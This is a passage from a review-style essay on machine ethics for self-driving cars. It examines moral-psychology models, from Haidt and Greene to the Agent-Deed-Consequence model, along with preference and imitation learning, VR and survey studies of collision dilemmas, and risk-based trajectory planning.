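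*Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that for almost two decades the evidence for dumbfounding consisted of a single unpublished study of 30 people, which is a thin basis for a theory. Royzman and colleagues found that participants tended not to believe the story's assurance that nobody came to harm, so they did have a reason for their judgement, but the experimenter had disallowed it. After accounting for such beliefs, Royzman and colleagues put the true rate of dumbfounding at about zero. McHugh and colleagues reply that this method wrongly excluded people at a rate of 50%, and that some dumbfounding remains under a more accurate method, though perhaps less than Haidt supposed. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* cite a further experiment, by Haidt and Bjorklund, in which half the participants had to do a distracting task at the same time. The distraction increased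 dumbfounding but left people's judgements unchanged, as one would expect if the reasons were not producing the judgements.

Even if dumbfounding is real, it may have little to do with traffic. McHugh and colleagues suggest that it arises with taboos because people seldom discuss them, and so learn that something is wrong without learning why. People discuss road safety all the time, and in a crash the reason for disapproval is usually obvious.

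Other rationalists accept that moral judgements are often quick, but deny that this makes reasoning unimportant. Pizarro and Bloom (2003), in *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions*, argue that earlier reasoning shapes later intuitions. A teacher angry at a student for missing an exam, for example, becomes sympathetic after learning of a death in the student's family. People also change their automatic reactions by choosing what to expose themselves to. Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, adds that conscious effort can interrupt the step from intuition to judgement. In one experiment she describes, researchers primed participants with personality traits, then asked for their impressions of a person. Only participants who wanted to be accurate and had attention to spare kept the primed traits out of their impressions.

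*Moral Psychology Must Not Be Based on Faith and Hope* (2010), a commentary defending Haidt's model, holds that intuition and reasoning are still far from equal partners. This dispute matters less to an engineer than one might expect, because if intuitions contain earlier reasoning in compressed form, they are arguably more worth copying. Copying them is harder for questions that nobody has had reason to think about before. Pizarro and Bloom note that people have no ready-made gut reaction to many modern moral issues, such as stem-cell research. How software should divide a small risk between a passenger and an oncoming driver seems to be another such issue.

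### Kuipers's robots

In *Toward Morality and Ethics for Robots*, Kuipers (2016) proposed building robot ethics on Haidt's model. Rules that match patterns in the current situation would trigger an action immediately, because a robot in traffic has no time to deliberate. A slower process would then construct a justification. Over a longer period, robots and people would exchange examples and explanations, and the community's shared judgements would gradually change the rules.

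Kuipers's starting point for the content of the fast rules was six "foundations" from Haidt's later work: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty, each with an opposite such as harm or cheating. Some carry over to driving quite naturally. Care applies to avoiding a child in the road, fairness to not pushing into a queue of merging traffic, and authority could apply to obeying traffic law. Loyalty is more doubtful, since in a car it would presumably mean favouring the passenger over everyone outside.

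Two years later, *How Can We Trust a Robot?* (Kuipers, 2018) replaced most of the rules with stored cases. Each case records a situation, the action taken, the resulting situation, and whether that result was judged good or bad. The software finds the cases most similar to the current situation, adapts the actions that turned out well and avoids those that turned out badly. Afterwards, when there is time, it assesses the outcome and stores a new case. A cluster of similar cases can eventually yield a general rule. The Confucian system CPW-Drive also retrieves similar stored scenes, but a language model then writes out its reasoning before choosing an action.

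In the earlier paper, Kuipers discusses a pedestrian, possibly a small child, who appears when the car can no longer stop. He thinks ethical driving starts earlier, with slowing down in a narrow street and leaving room at blind entries, and that whom the car should put at risk is the wrong question and has no right answer. His later work explains how a car could learn to drive this way. Near misses are much more common than true dilemmas, and software can search the record of a near miss for an earlier point at which a different choice would have avoided the danger. A good driver brakes when a ball bounces out from between parked cars, even though the ball is no threat to the car, because a child may be chasing it. In the child-in-the-road scene, much of the moral quality of the driving therefore depends on what the car does in the seconds before the table of risks begins.

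Social correction would work differently in cars than in people. People have to be persuaded one at a time, but Kuipers observes that engineers may be able to copy moral expertise from one robot to a sufficiently similar one. After reviewing one case in which a car passed a cyclist badly, a company could change the behaviour of every car it operates, though it could spread a mistake just as quickly.

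### What written rules leave out

The appeal of this approach is clearest in ordinary driving. How much room a cyclist needs depends on the wind, a wet drain cover ahead, whether a child is on the back, and whether the rider has just glanced over a shoulder. An experienced driver takes all this in without listing it, but someone writing a rule would have to anticipate every factor and combination. Kuipers compares the boundary between right and wrong to a fractal, a shape with detail at every scale that a simple line can follow only roughly. A large collection of human reactions might follow it more closely.

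Intuitions may also reflect consequences that a narrow calculation omits. Kuipers considers a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy man and using his organs. Almost everyone rejects this. He argues that if people knew doctors did such things, they would avoid routine examinations and many more would die of undetected cancer, so the intuition gives the better answer even by utilitarian standards. Similarly, in the case of the child in the road, somebody who feels that the car must not swerve at an uninvolved driver may be responding to the value of a general expectation that oncoming cars stay on their own side. The risk figures for a single incident leave out that value.

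Machine learning can reproduce many human reactions from examples without anyone having to explain how people arrive at them. In a table comparing reasoning with intuition, Haidt described reasoning as something that any rule-following machine could take over, and intuition as dependent on the brain and body that house it. But he also described intuition there as pattern matching by many processes running in parallel, which is a fair description of a neural network too.

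Trust is a further reason to transfer human moral intuitions to cars. People can cooperate with a car more easily if it takes turns, signals what it is about to do and gives way when they expect it to. Kuipers argues that a car earns trust by consistently following such shared norms, and that when cars share the same ethical knowledge, one car's conduct is evidence of how all the others will behave. This is plausible, but he offers no measurements of trust to support it.

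However, intuitions also respond to things that should not matter. Haidt cites research in which people assume that attractive strangers are kind and apply racial stereotypes automatically. He stresses that his model describes how people judge, not how they should, and cites work showing that following moral intuitions in public policy can have disastrous results. Fine describes people who hold back a stereotype because they think applying it is wrong, but this takes attention, so a dataset of fast answers would contain the stereotype without the correction.

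### One number for each obstacle

In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) tested how simple a model of moral judgements could be. They think that a full model of human moral psychology is out of reach for now, and that software for a particular context should follow the decisions people make there.

Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and sat in the driver's seat of a car on a suburban road. Two obstacles appeared out of fog, one in each lane, and the participant used the arrow keys to choose which to hit. The car had no brakes. There were 17 obstacles, including objects, animals, people and groups, plus an empty lane as a control. The fog and the car's speed gave participants either four seconds or one second to choose.

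The study had 105 participants aged 18 to 60, 76 of them men, and most were university students or visitors to a philosophy conference. Sütfeld and colleagues excluded one who had misunderstood the task and three whose choices went against the model's predictions more than half the time. Excluding people whose choices contradict a model makes the model look more accurate, although three people can't have made much difference here. The remaining 101 each made nine choices at each speed, or 909 per condition.

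A value-of-life model gives every obstacle one number and predicts choices from the differences:

chance of sparing A and hitting B = 1 / (1 + e^−(value of A − value of B))

This is a logistic function. It gives 50% when the values are equal, 73% when they differ by 1, and 88% when they differ by 2. The full version also has terms for the car's starting lane and for any general preference for left or right. In the four-second condition, a boy had a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12. The difference of 0.64 gives a 65.5% chance that a participant would spare the boy.

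Sütfeld and colleagues compared this model with one that had a separate number for every pair of obstacles, and with a simpler one that had a single number for each of five categories: empty lane, objects, animals, people and groups. They tested each model on choices they had not used to fit it.

| Model | Numbers to fit | Accuracy with 4 seconds | Accuracy with 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number per pair | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
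| One number per obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| One number per category | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

The model that fitted a number to each pair produced circular preferences. Participants appeared to value a goat above a boar, a boar above a deer, and a deer above a goat. But this model predicted slightly worse than the one with a single scale, so the circular pattern was probably noise.

The category model practically matched the 91.6% accuracy, even though it treats all individual people as equal. Most of that accuracy therefore comes from participants sparing people before animals and animals before objects. This ranking is useful for a car and not very controversial. The study contains little evidence about choices between one person and another. The values for a man and a woman, 2.12 and 1.79, imply that participants would hit the man 41.8% of the time. Only five of the trials with four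 seconds presented that choice, and participants hit the man in four of them.

People were much less consistent when they had one second to decide instead of four. When one lane was empty, making the right choice obvious, they hit the obstacle in 12.0% of trials with one second, compared with 2.8% with four. The spread of the fitted values halved. Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that software may be preferable to people for decisions under severe time pressure, though they can't tell whether haste made the judgements less clear or just caused more wrong key presses.

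This complicates the case for transferring intuitions. Both conditions were quick compared with most research on moral dilemmas, where even hurried participants usually have about eight seconds. Yet the fastest answers, which are closest to what a driver does in an emergency, were the least worth copying. Sütfeld and colleagues want cars to use the four-second judgement and carry it out in milliseconds.

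### Adding probabilities to the child in the road

For the child in the road, the model compares the boy's value of 2.76 with the oncoming driver's 2.12, if the driver is a man, and gives a 65.5% chance that a person would swerve. The model treats both collisions as certain, so the result would be the same if braking in lane had a 1% chance of hitting the child instead of 50%. It also leaves out the passenger, because nobody inside the virtual car was at risk.

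The obvious fix is to multiply each person's value by their risk and add the results. If *c* is the child's value and *a* is an adult's, the expected loss is 0.30*c* + 0.01*a* for braking in lane and 0.05*c* + 0.24*a* for swerving. Swerving is then better whenever the child's value is more than 0.92 times an adult's, so the car swerves on any scale that values children at least as much as adults.

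The fitted values can't simply go into this sum, though. The logistic formula depends only on differences between values, so adding 10 to every value wouldn't change its predictions. But it would lower the ratio of the boy's value to the man's from 1.30 to 1.05, and the car would accept less extra danger to adults to protect the child. An engineer needs a true zero, perhaps the value of hitting nothing, and evidence that people weigh values by probability in this way. Sütfeld and colleagues say that a regression model could include the probability of injury, but they leave open how probability affects people's judgements.

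A predicted probability also has to be turned into a single decision. A 65.5% chance of sparing the boy means that about a third of people would do the opposite. A motion planner that always picks the higher value would spare him every time, and would give the minority's view no weight in any case it faced.

### Learning a score from comparisons

Preference learning extends the same idea to whole situations. People say which of two options is better. Software fits a scoring function to their answers, and engineers then train a second system to choose actions that score well. Chatbot developers use this method widely.

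Mbrice and colleagues applied it to crashes in their Ethical Decision Head, the component that they trained on 200 imagined collisions. They used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This has the same form as the value-of-life formula, but the scores come from a neural network instead of a table with one number per obstacle. The network calculates each score from the action and 40 numbers that describe the situation, such as speed, lane position and how many pedestrians are in each direction. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probabilities to the choices that raters made. If 70 out of 100 raters preferred swerving in the child-in-the-road scene, the score for swerving should end up about 0.85 higher than the score for braking in lane. Showing raters the risks before they answer would also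 deal with the missing probabilities.

The component takes over when braking can no longer prevent a collision. The learned score made up 70% of its training signal, and fixed safety constraints made up the rest. After this training, its agreement with the rule of hitting the fewest pedestrians was only 42.5%, compared with 90.3% without the human preferences. Mbrice and colleagues attribute the difference to raters favouring inaction or self-sacrifice over redirecting harm, and say the software faithfully learned ethics as people practise it.

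Another result makes this hard to accept. After training on human preferences, the component never swerved left in the 200 scenarios. Swerving left was the correct action under the rule in 100 of them, so a program that always swerved left would have scored 50%. A preference for inaction could explain why the component often kept going, but not why it swerved right and never left.

A failed training run would explain this. In the caption to a graph of the training signal, Mbrice and colleagues attribute the divergence to overfitting, meaning that the scoring network had fitted noise in the preferences. They checked the training with the Kantian rule, but because that rule has a single right answer, the check could not show whether the system could learn when to go left. The two headline figures are also not quite comparable, because 42.5% is a score on test cases and 90.3% is the highest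 point on a training curve.

The software copied the raters if they rarely preferred a left swerve even when it would have spared the most people, and failed to learn from them if they often preferred it. Mbrice and colleagues do not report how often the raters preferred it, or how well the scoring network predicted comparisons outside its training data. They measured agreement with a utilitarian rule, which is the wrong test for a system meant to match people. Even a perfect match would reveal the preferences of only two people. The experiment is better evidence of how easily preference learning can go wrong than of what human morality is like.

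### Imitating drivers

Both of these methods begin with people choosing between outcomes in imagined crashes. Developers of self-driving cars use a different kind of human data, recordings of people driving, on a much larger scale. In imitation learning, a network receives the car's sensor data at each moment and learns to produce the path the human driver took. End-to-end systems often rely on this for much of their training, commonly with further training in simulation.

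A network trained on recordings of human driving learns without anyone labelling actions as right or wrong. It may learn to leave a cyclist more room on a windy day because the recorded drivers did, and in this sense imitation captures context better than a questionnaire could. Imitation also reproduces bad habits, such as rolling through stop signs. Sütfeld and colleagues cite a 2008 American survey in which human error played a crucial role in 93% of crashes. Developers can leave bad driving out of the training data, but they are then making moral judgements themselves by deciding which drivers to copy.

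Imitation is likely to be weakest in emergencies. Recordings contain few of them, and in those few the driver often acted by reflex. A small error can also put the car in a position that no recorded driver was ever in, leaving the network no close example to follow.

What people do can differ greatly from what they approve of. Sütfeld and colleagues describe an experiment on the bridge version of the trolley problem. When participants read about it, around 10% endorsed pushing the stranger off, but in virtual reality up to 70% pushed. Software trained on the written answers would have learned the opposite policy from software trained on the actions.

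The same could happen with the child in the road. Suppose most drivers in the recordings braked and stayed in their lane because that was all they had time to do, but most of them said afterwards that they wished they had swerved. A system trained to imitate these drivers would brake in lane, while one trained on their preferences would swerve.

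## The case for models that combine intuition and reasoning

A driver may decide in about a second to brake in lane, then later, with time to think, wish they had swerved. Dual-process accounts treat both responses as moral judgements, the first from fast intuition and the second from slow reasoning. If people do work this way, software that copies only their intuition or only their reasoning leaves out part of the process. Several researchers have therefore looked for a model that includes both.

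### Greene's account and its evidence

Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, developed the best-known dual-process account to explain why people respond differently to two versions of the trolley problem. Most people would flip a switch to divert the trolley, killing one person to save five, but most would not push a man off a bridge to save the same number. Greene argues that the thought of pushing somebody sets off a quick emotional reaction against it. The thought of flipping the switch does this much less, which leaves people free to compare five deaths with one. On this account, quick reactions tend to produce deontological judgements, which depend on rules and duties, and deliberation tends to produce utilitarian ones.

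Greene's first evidence came from brain scans in 2001, which showed more activity in regions associated with emotion when people considered dilemmas about harming someone up close than when they considered dilemmas like the switch. In 2008, he and his colleagues asked people to watch for digits on a screen while judging dilemmas. The extra task slowed utilitarian answers but not deontological ones, as one would expect if only utilitarian answers take effort. But it didn't make utilitarian answers less common, so the result supports the account less strongly than the slowdown alone suggests.

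The account links fast judgements to emotion and emotion to rules. Rhim and colleagues, who otherwise build on dual-process theory, object that this oversimplifies. People also make quick, unconscious judgements from experience rather than emotion. Kuipers's good driver, for example, may brake for a bouncing ball without feeling anything in particular. Some emotions are also slow. Rhim and colleagues class fear and surprise as fast, but relief and embarrassment as products of deliberate thought. A cyclist may feel relief only after working out how close the car came.

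When researchers collect human judgements for a self-driving car, a time limit controls only how quickly people answer. It doesn't guarantee that hurried answers are emotional or that unhurried ones are well reasoned.

### Five seconds or thirty

Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, ran seven studies to test the account on cars. They adapted their pictures from the Moral Machine, a website that has collected millions of answers to collision dilemmas. In the first study, 807 Americans saw a car that had to kill either a pedestrian on a crossing or its only passenger. Participants imagined being the pedestrian, the passenger or an observer, and had either five or thirty seconds to choose. Those given five seconds sacrificed the pedestrian 21.5% of the time, compared with 36.5% for those given thirty.

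This difference doesn't show that deliberation makes people more utilitarian, because with one life on each side, counting lives favors neither choice. Frank and colleagues needed the third study, which put a second passenger in the car, to test whether it does. The table gives the percentage of participants who sacrificed the pedestrian with one passenger (from the second study) and with two.

| Imagined position | One passenger, hurried | One passenger, unhurried | Two passengers, hurried | Two passengers, unhurried |
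|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 17.0 | 24.2 | 4.3 | 60.0 |
| Passenger | 22.0 | 41.3 | 28.8 | 50.0 |
| Observer | 22.4 | 29.1 | 26.4 | 42.2 |

The extra life mattered mainly to people who had time to think about it, as Greene would predict. The most dramatic figure, 4.3%, probably represents two people, since the third study divided 286 participants into six groups.

The way Frank and colleagues formed the groups is also a problem. Their survey software let people overrun the time limit, so they removed anyone in the hurried group who took more than seven seconds and anyone in the unhurried group who took less. In the first study, this excluded almost a quarter of the sample. It also removed naturally quick people from the unhurried group and naturally slow people from the hurried one, so part of the difference between the groups may come from temperament instead of the kind of thinking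 they used.

The seventh study, in which 128 people in a Danish laboratory made 84 choices each, avoided this by repeating any dilemma they had not answered in time. Time pressure still lowered the odds of sacrificing pedestrians, but by 29%, compared with 56% in the first study. Other factors had much larger effects. The odds were 4.6 times higher with four passengers than with one, 2.9 times higher when participants imagined themselves as a passenger instead of a pedestrian, and 3.6 times higher when the pedestrian was crossing against a red light. An earlier study had found the opposite for red lights, probably because participants thought the light in the picture was meant for the car.

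Frank and colleagues call the hurried preference for sparing the pedestrian deontological, but that label is doubtful. Many deontologists care whether the car steers into somebody or carries on, yet people's choices hardly changed when the second study reversed which person would die if the car did nothing. The passenger is also just as innocent as the pedestrian. Their other suggestion, that Americans learn at a young age that drivers must not hurt pedestrians, fits the results better, and a rule learned in childhood can work very fast without much emotion.

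Judgements also changed with details that should be irrelevant. In the fifth study, the passenger sat either in the front left seat or in the back, with nobody driving in either case. The odds of sacrificing the pedestrian more than doubled when the passenger was in the back, apparently because people hold whoever sits in the driver's seat responsible.

It isn't even clear where intuition ends and reasoning begins. In the virtual-reality experiment by Sütfeld and colleagues, the slower condition gave people four seconds, which would count as hurried in this context. An engineer collecting judgements has to set a time limit, and that limit changes what the car learns. Greene's account predicts the direction of the change, but it only describes how people make judgements, so it can't be used to decide which answer the car should use when the intuitive and reasoned answers conflict.

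### From framing to intention

Rhim and colleagues try to show how intuition and reasoning combine when a person decides what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable crash. Their framework broadly follows Rest's four steps but splits judgement into an intuitive stage and a rational one.

The process starts with issue framing, in which the person forms a view of what is at stake. Someone who sees a coming collision as a threat to their own life is likely to reach a different answer from someone who sees it as a question of limiting the total harm. Intuitive judgement follows, including emotions such as compassion for the injured, guilt, and anger at whoever caused the crash. The person may also reflect at this stage, asking whether they have all the facts and have read them correctly. In one of Rhim and colleagues' examples, the car can obey traffic law only by causing more harm overall.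 The person's immediate reaction is that obeying the law is right, but reflecting on the likely deaths may change their mind.

At the rational judgement stage that follows, the person may mostly keep the intuition, rely mostly on reasoning because the intuition was weak, or reason from the intuition to a more considered judgement. Rhim and colleagues expect people involved in the crash to rely on intuition and bystanders to rely on reasoning. In the last stage, the person forms an intention about what the car should do.

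These stages are influenced by moral intensity, roughly in Jones's sense but as the person perceives it, and by personal moral philosophy, which has two scales, idealism and relativism. Idealists believe that the right action can always avoid harming others, and relativists doubt that universal moral rules exist. Rhim and colleagues predict that people with higher incomes will be more idealistic and less relativistic, and that more educated people will be the reverse. They add that income tends to rise with education, and that wealthier people will probably adopt self-driving cars first. The two predictions therefore conflict for well-paid graduates, who are likely to be among the first users.

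The framework is conceptual, and its authors say that nobody has tested its propositions. They also doubt that programming intuitions directly into a car is feasible. They suggest more modest measures, such as adjustable parameters that make a car more or less likely to break a road rule for the good of the group, depending on the country. Even this would require firmer facts than they have, because they first report that the dominant moral outlook in Western cultures is "subjectivism", which is high in relativism, and soon afterwards that it is "exceptionism", which is low in relativism. An engineer would turn the parameter up for the first and down for the second.

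Copying the role of moral intensity would also be awkward. Rhim and colleagues expect people to go through longer cycles of judgement when a situation seems more serious, but a car usually has the least time in the most serious situations.

The framework predicts that the passenger, the oncoming driver and a parent on the pavement may interpret the scene with the child in the road differently and want different things. This description is quite believable, but it doesn't determine which path the car should take.

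### Agent, deed and consequence

The Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model comes closer to something a motion planner could use. According to the model, people judge conduct by combining their evaluations of the person, the act and the outcome. Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine, who proposed it in 2014, considered each evaluation an intuition and matched the three to virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism, respectively. The model therefore combines three kinds of consideration, rather than two kinds of process as in Greene's account. If a kind driver (A+) runs a red light (D−) and gets an injured passenger to hospital in time (C+), the good character and outcome can outweigh the broken rule.

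*Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment* (Dubljević, 2020) proposed building the model into self-driving cars. In its main example, five terrorists in a truck run down pedestrians and drive head-on at self-driving cars. A car that only counts lives steers into a pedestrian on the pavement, because that kills one person instead of the five in the truck. It makes the same choice at every encounter, so the attackers can plan for it. A car that puts its passengers and bodywork first also hits the pedestrian, because this does less damage to the car.

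In Dubljević's proposal, the cars would detect that the truck keeps ramming people and pass on a warning. Cars with passengers would then stop prioritizing the five attackers' lives over those of individual pedestrians. Empty cars would no longer break traffic law to get out of the truck's way and might form a roadblock.

The example works against a very simple utilitarian car that considers each collision separately. A car that also counted the attackers' future victims would have a good utilitarian reason to stop the truck. Dubljević concedes in a footnote that a more complex utilitarian algorithm might do better, but says he knows of none that takes malicious intent into account.

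He doesn't think engineers need to program duties or intentions. For deeds, cars already do the functional equivalent of obeying the law. For consequences, he suggests facial recognition, to limit the number of people hurt. For agents, he borrows a military technology, "identification friend or foe", in which transponders tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Law-abiding road users would be "friends", harmless rule-breakers "neutral" or "unknown", and those doing considerable harm "enemies". Every vehicle would have to carry a transponder.

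A "malfunctioning" label would cover broken-down vehicles. A car stuck behind a stalled lorry could then cross a no-passing line to get round it. Gerdes and Thornton's soft constraints already allow this without requiring a judgment of anyone's character.

More importantly, the labels record people's past actions, which are all a car could observe, rather than their character. The attackers would be labeled friends at the start of the day and enemies only after hitting people. A wrong label would also be dangerous, and a car might mistake a driver whose accelerator had jammed for an enemy.

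### Testing the model in everyday traffic

*Morality on the road* (2025) was the first experimental test of the ADC model on traffic. Michael Pflanzer and colleagues surveyed 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. Participants read two stories and rated each driver's conduct from 1 to 10. In one, a caring or abusive parent is driving a child to school. The parent either stops at a yellow light or speeds up to beat it, and the child either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident. In the other, a man who is either kind or hostile to a stray dog drives his mother's cat to the vet. He either obeys the rules or ignores a stop sign, and either arrives safely or causes an accident. Each story had eight versions, one for every combination, and each participant read one version of each story.

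All three components affected the ratings. Across both stories, the deed accounted for about 10% of the variation, the agent for 5% and the consequence for 4%. But the eight versions of the cat story produced no reliable differences. In the school story alone, the agent's character accounted for 15%, slightly more than the deed at 12%, and the consequence for 4%.

The components also interacted. If *A* and *D* are 1 when the driver and the deed are good and 0 when they are bad, the four average ratings work out as:

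rating = 2.87 + 1.72*A* + 1.80*D* + 1.38*AD*

Obeying the rule added 1.80 points for a bad driver but 3.18 for a good one. A cost function that only adds a term for character to a term for rules can't reproduce this pattern. It would also need a term for their product.

Pflanzer and colleagues expected participants' own moral theories to affect how they weighted the components, with utilitarians caring most about consequences, for example, but found no such effect. In AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make 'Moral' Decisions*, Dubljević concluded from this result that "we can generalize the findings". That conclusion was premature because the questionnaire that sorted participants into schools of thought had rather low reliability, which would tend to hide differences between the schools, and it put only 37 people in the deontological group.

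A later, larger test by some of the same researchers gave different results. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) showed slightly adapted versions of the two stories to 457 professional ethicists. About half read the stories, and the others watched them as computer-generated video. The researchers also showed five stories to 146 students in a room with a 360-degree screen. The table gives the difference in average rating, in points, between the good and bad version of each component.

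| Participants and format | Agent | Deed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, text (2025) | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Ethicists, text (2026) | 1.1 | −1.4 | 2.0 |
| Ethicists, video (2026) | 3.7 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Students, 360-degree video (2026) | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Ethicists who read the stories gave higher ratings to drivers who broke the rules. Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation, though readers may have seen rolling past a stop sign as a minor breach of convention. Ethicists who watched the videos gave almost the same ratings whether or not the car crashed. Both videos opened with a striking scene of kindness or cruelty, which may have overshadowed the minor accident at the end.

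Again, participants' moral theories did not significantly change the weight they gave to each component, but the format did, enough to change the components' order and reverse the sign of one. It seems fairly safe to conclude that people consider character, rules and outcomes, but we can't determine from these experiments how much each should count in a car's software.

### The child in the road again

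Cecchini and Dubljević (2025), in *Moral Complexity in Traffic*, extend the model from drivers to automated driving systems. They classify the decisions such systems make, with the aim of bringing several ethical considerations into one framework and checking whether they are consistent. For the software itself, Pflanzer and colleagues suggest giving each component a value between 0 and 1, along with a weight. The simplest version would be:

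score = *w*ₐ × agent + *w*ᵈ × deed + *w*ᶜ × consequence

The car chooses the option with the highest score, whereas with a cost function it would choose the lowest. In the scene with the child, the same car with the same aims would take either path, so the agent value is identical for both and cancels out. The deed value is 1 for staying in lane and, on a strict reading, 0 for crossing the line. If the consequence value is 1 minus the total risk, it is 0.69 for braking and 0.71 for swerving. The car then brakes in lane unless consequences weigh more than 50 times as much as deeds.

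That result depends heavily on two choices the model leaves open. Crossing a line to save a child is arguably only slightly wrong, so an engineer might score it 0.9. The consequence value could also reflect the risk to the person in most danger, which is 0.30 for braking and 0.12 for swerving. With both changes and equal weights, the car swerves. The ADC model specifies the considerations, but in this scene an engineer can get either manoeuvre from it.

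Pflanzer and colleagues also note that their participants knew how each drive had ended, whereas a car has to choose based on risk. People tend to judge a driver as more reckless when the same risky choice turns out badly, so weights fitted to judgments of known outcomes may not suit decisions made before the outcome is known.

### Whose character?

In the experiments, the agent was a person with a history of kindness or cruelty. When software drives, several things could be considered the agent, but none fits that role well.

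*Morality on the road* contrasts a car rushing an injured person to hospital with one fleeing the police after a robbery. Most people would probably make allowances for the first because of the passenger's situation. A car could ask its passenger to declare an emergency, but people who were only late for work could declare one too.

Cecchini and colleagues accept that cars aren't moral agents in the human sense, but argue that a car's goals and driving style work somewhat like intentions and character. Observers may see hard acceleration as aggressive and giving way at a junction as kind, so developers could program cues of good character, such as gentle braking or courtesy at junctions. The suggestion has some merit, since a car that brakes early is easier for a pedestrian to read. But the experiments varied whether a parent was abusive, not how smoothly anyone drove, so they provide no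 direct evidence that driving style has the same effect. And if courteous driving does make people more forgiving, a company could improve its cars' ratings without making them any safer.

A planner could also evaluate the other people involved, as with Dubljević's labels. In the scene with the child, the child has no transponder, and the car has perhaps two seconds of camera footage from which to judge anyone's character. The footage does show that the child ran out. In the Danish study by Frank and colleagues, having a child among the pedestrians cut the odds of sacrificing them by about a third, but crossing on red multiplied the odds by 3.6. Combined, these figures imply that the odds of being sacrificed are more than twice as high for a child who crosses on red as for an adult who crosses lawfully. Software fitted to such answers would give a seven-year-old less protection for running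 out, as children that age often do.

### Are neural networks a car's intuition?

Dual-process theory might also help engineers organise software. Psychologists often call the fast, automatic process System 1 and the slow, controlled one System 2. Rhim and colleagues note that self-driving cars typically use opaque neural networks for fast, low-level processing and transparent conditional rules for high-level decisions. They suggest that studying the two systems in people may help engineers balance effectiveness with the ability to explain what a car does.

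The analogy fails on speed, the feature it is based on. A computer can check a rule such as "brake if the gap is under ten metres" far faster than a large neural network can recognise a pedestrian, so in an emergency the rule may well act as the reflex. In the Confucian system CPW-Drive, the part that slowly writes out its reasons is a neural network.

The two kinds of software also do different jobs from the two kinds of thinking. A person's moral intuition is already a judgment that something is wrong, whereas a perception network outputs only an object's position and probable identity, and the judgment comes later. End-to-end systems are a better match because they produce a path directly, but they have no separate reasoning to check it.

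Neural networks do resemble intuitions in one way, since both are about equally hard to inspect. That is a good argument for putting explicit rules around a network but, as with Rest's steps, the argument doesn't depend on how people think.

### When a model sees the dilemma

A recent experiment seems at first to support the analogy. Vision-language models are neural networks that take in both pictures and text, and some developers hope to use them in robots and cars. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on the same moral dilemmas in three forms. Each dilemma was presented as a short text, as an image in the style of a computer game with the text embedded in it, and as the model's own written description of that image. The third form served as a control. If a model chose differently with the image than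 with the description, the extra detail in the scene could not be the reason.

In one test, acting would save some people and sacrifice others, in ratios from 1:10 to 10:1. With text, Llama 3.2 90B chose to act about 10% of the time at the worst ratio and 60% at the best, but with images it acted 30% to 35% of the time whatever the ratio. LLaVA 1.6 went from almost never acting with text to almost always acting with images, even when this sacrificed far more people than it saved. Most models responded to model-written descriptions of the images much as they did to the short text, so the image itself seems to have made the difference. The models could also read the text embedded in the images accurately, which rules out simple misreading.

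Yang and colleagues interpret this as a dual-process effect, in which images activate intuition-like pathways that override more deliberate reasoning. But they measured only the answers, and the same network produced both sets, so they have no direct evidence of two pathways.

The answers also changed in the opposite direction to the one Greene's account predicts, which is that a vivid scene should make people more reluctant to use somebody as a means of saving others. Llama was less likely to act when the plan required this in the text version, but this difference disappeared with images. Images also made LLaVA more likely to act when it stood to benefit itself. These changes don't look much like the effects of human moral intuition.

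Yang and colleagues also offer the simpler explanation that developers do most safety training on text, so its effects don't fully extend to images. Differences between the models fit this explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash was fairly consistent across formats in weighing numbers of lives, and the larger of two Qwen models was more consistent than the smaller. Newer models have since replaced all six, and game-style pictures are very different from real street footage. Even so, a developer who checks a driving model's moral choices with written questions can't assume it will make the same choices from camera images.

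## The case for governing risk by principle instead of copying human judgement

A fourth position starts from what the car does to the people around it, rather than from human reasoning, intuition or a combination of the two. A moving car always puts somebody at a small risk, and its choice of path determines how much risk each person bears. On this view, the public should decide what counts as a fair distribution of risk, through law and principles that anyone can read, and how people actually make moral decisions has no special authority over the answer.

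When a car overtakes a cyclist, passing close saves the passenger a few seconds but endangers the cyclist. Moving further out protects the cyclist but brings the car nearer to oncoming traffic, and staying behind takes longer. This is not a collision dilemma, because none of these options makes a crash certain. A human driver makes this choice a few times a day. If a setting added a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a cyclist to each of Waymo's 500,000 rides a week, its cars would hit about 26 more cyclists a year.

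Poszler quotes a 2016 warning from the US Department of Transportation that programming can establish a decision rule with ethical consequences even where no one intended one. If manufacturers are left to set that rule themselves, it may well favour passengers over other people. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) cites research showing that passengers have a personal incentive to ride in cars that protect them whatever the harm to others, which gives companies a reason to build such cars. Pedestrians need a public rule to protect them because they don't buy the cars that might hit them.

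Governments already regulate risk by principle. A speed limit sets a trade-off between danger and travel time for every driver, and they can set it without a theory of drivers' moral thinking. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that human drivers act mainly on instinct and don't calculate risks, but they don't see this as a reason for cars to do the same. Poszler opens her dissertation with the philosopher John Stuart Mill's remark that our duty is to amend our own nature, not to follow it.

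### Estimating the risk to each person

Geisslinger and colleagues turned this position into open-source software. At each time step, their planner generates many candidate paths and estimates the risk each path poses to every road user. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity and scores only those in the highest level available.

Risk has the same definition as in the scene with the child. A neural network predicts each road user's future position as a bell-shaped distribution around the most likely one. The planner combines this prediction with the road users' shapes and the car's planned position to estimate the probability of a collision. It considers only uncertainty about other road users' movements, not errors in the car's sensors and steering.

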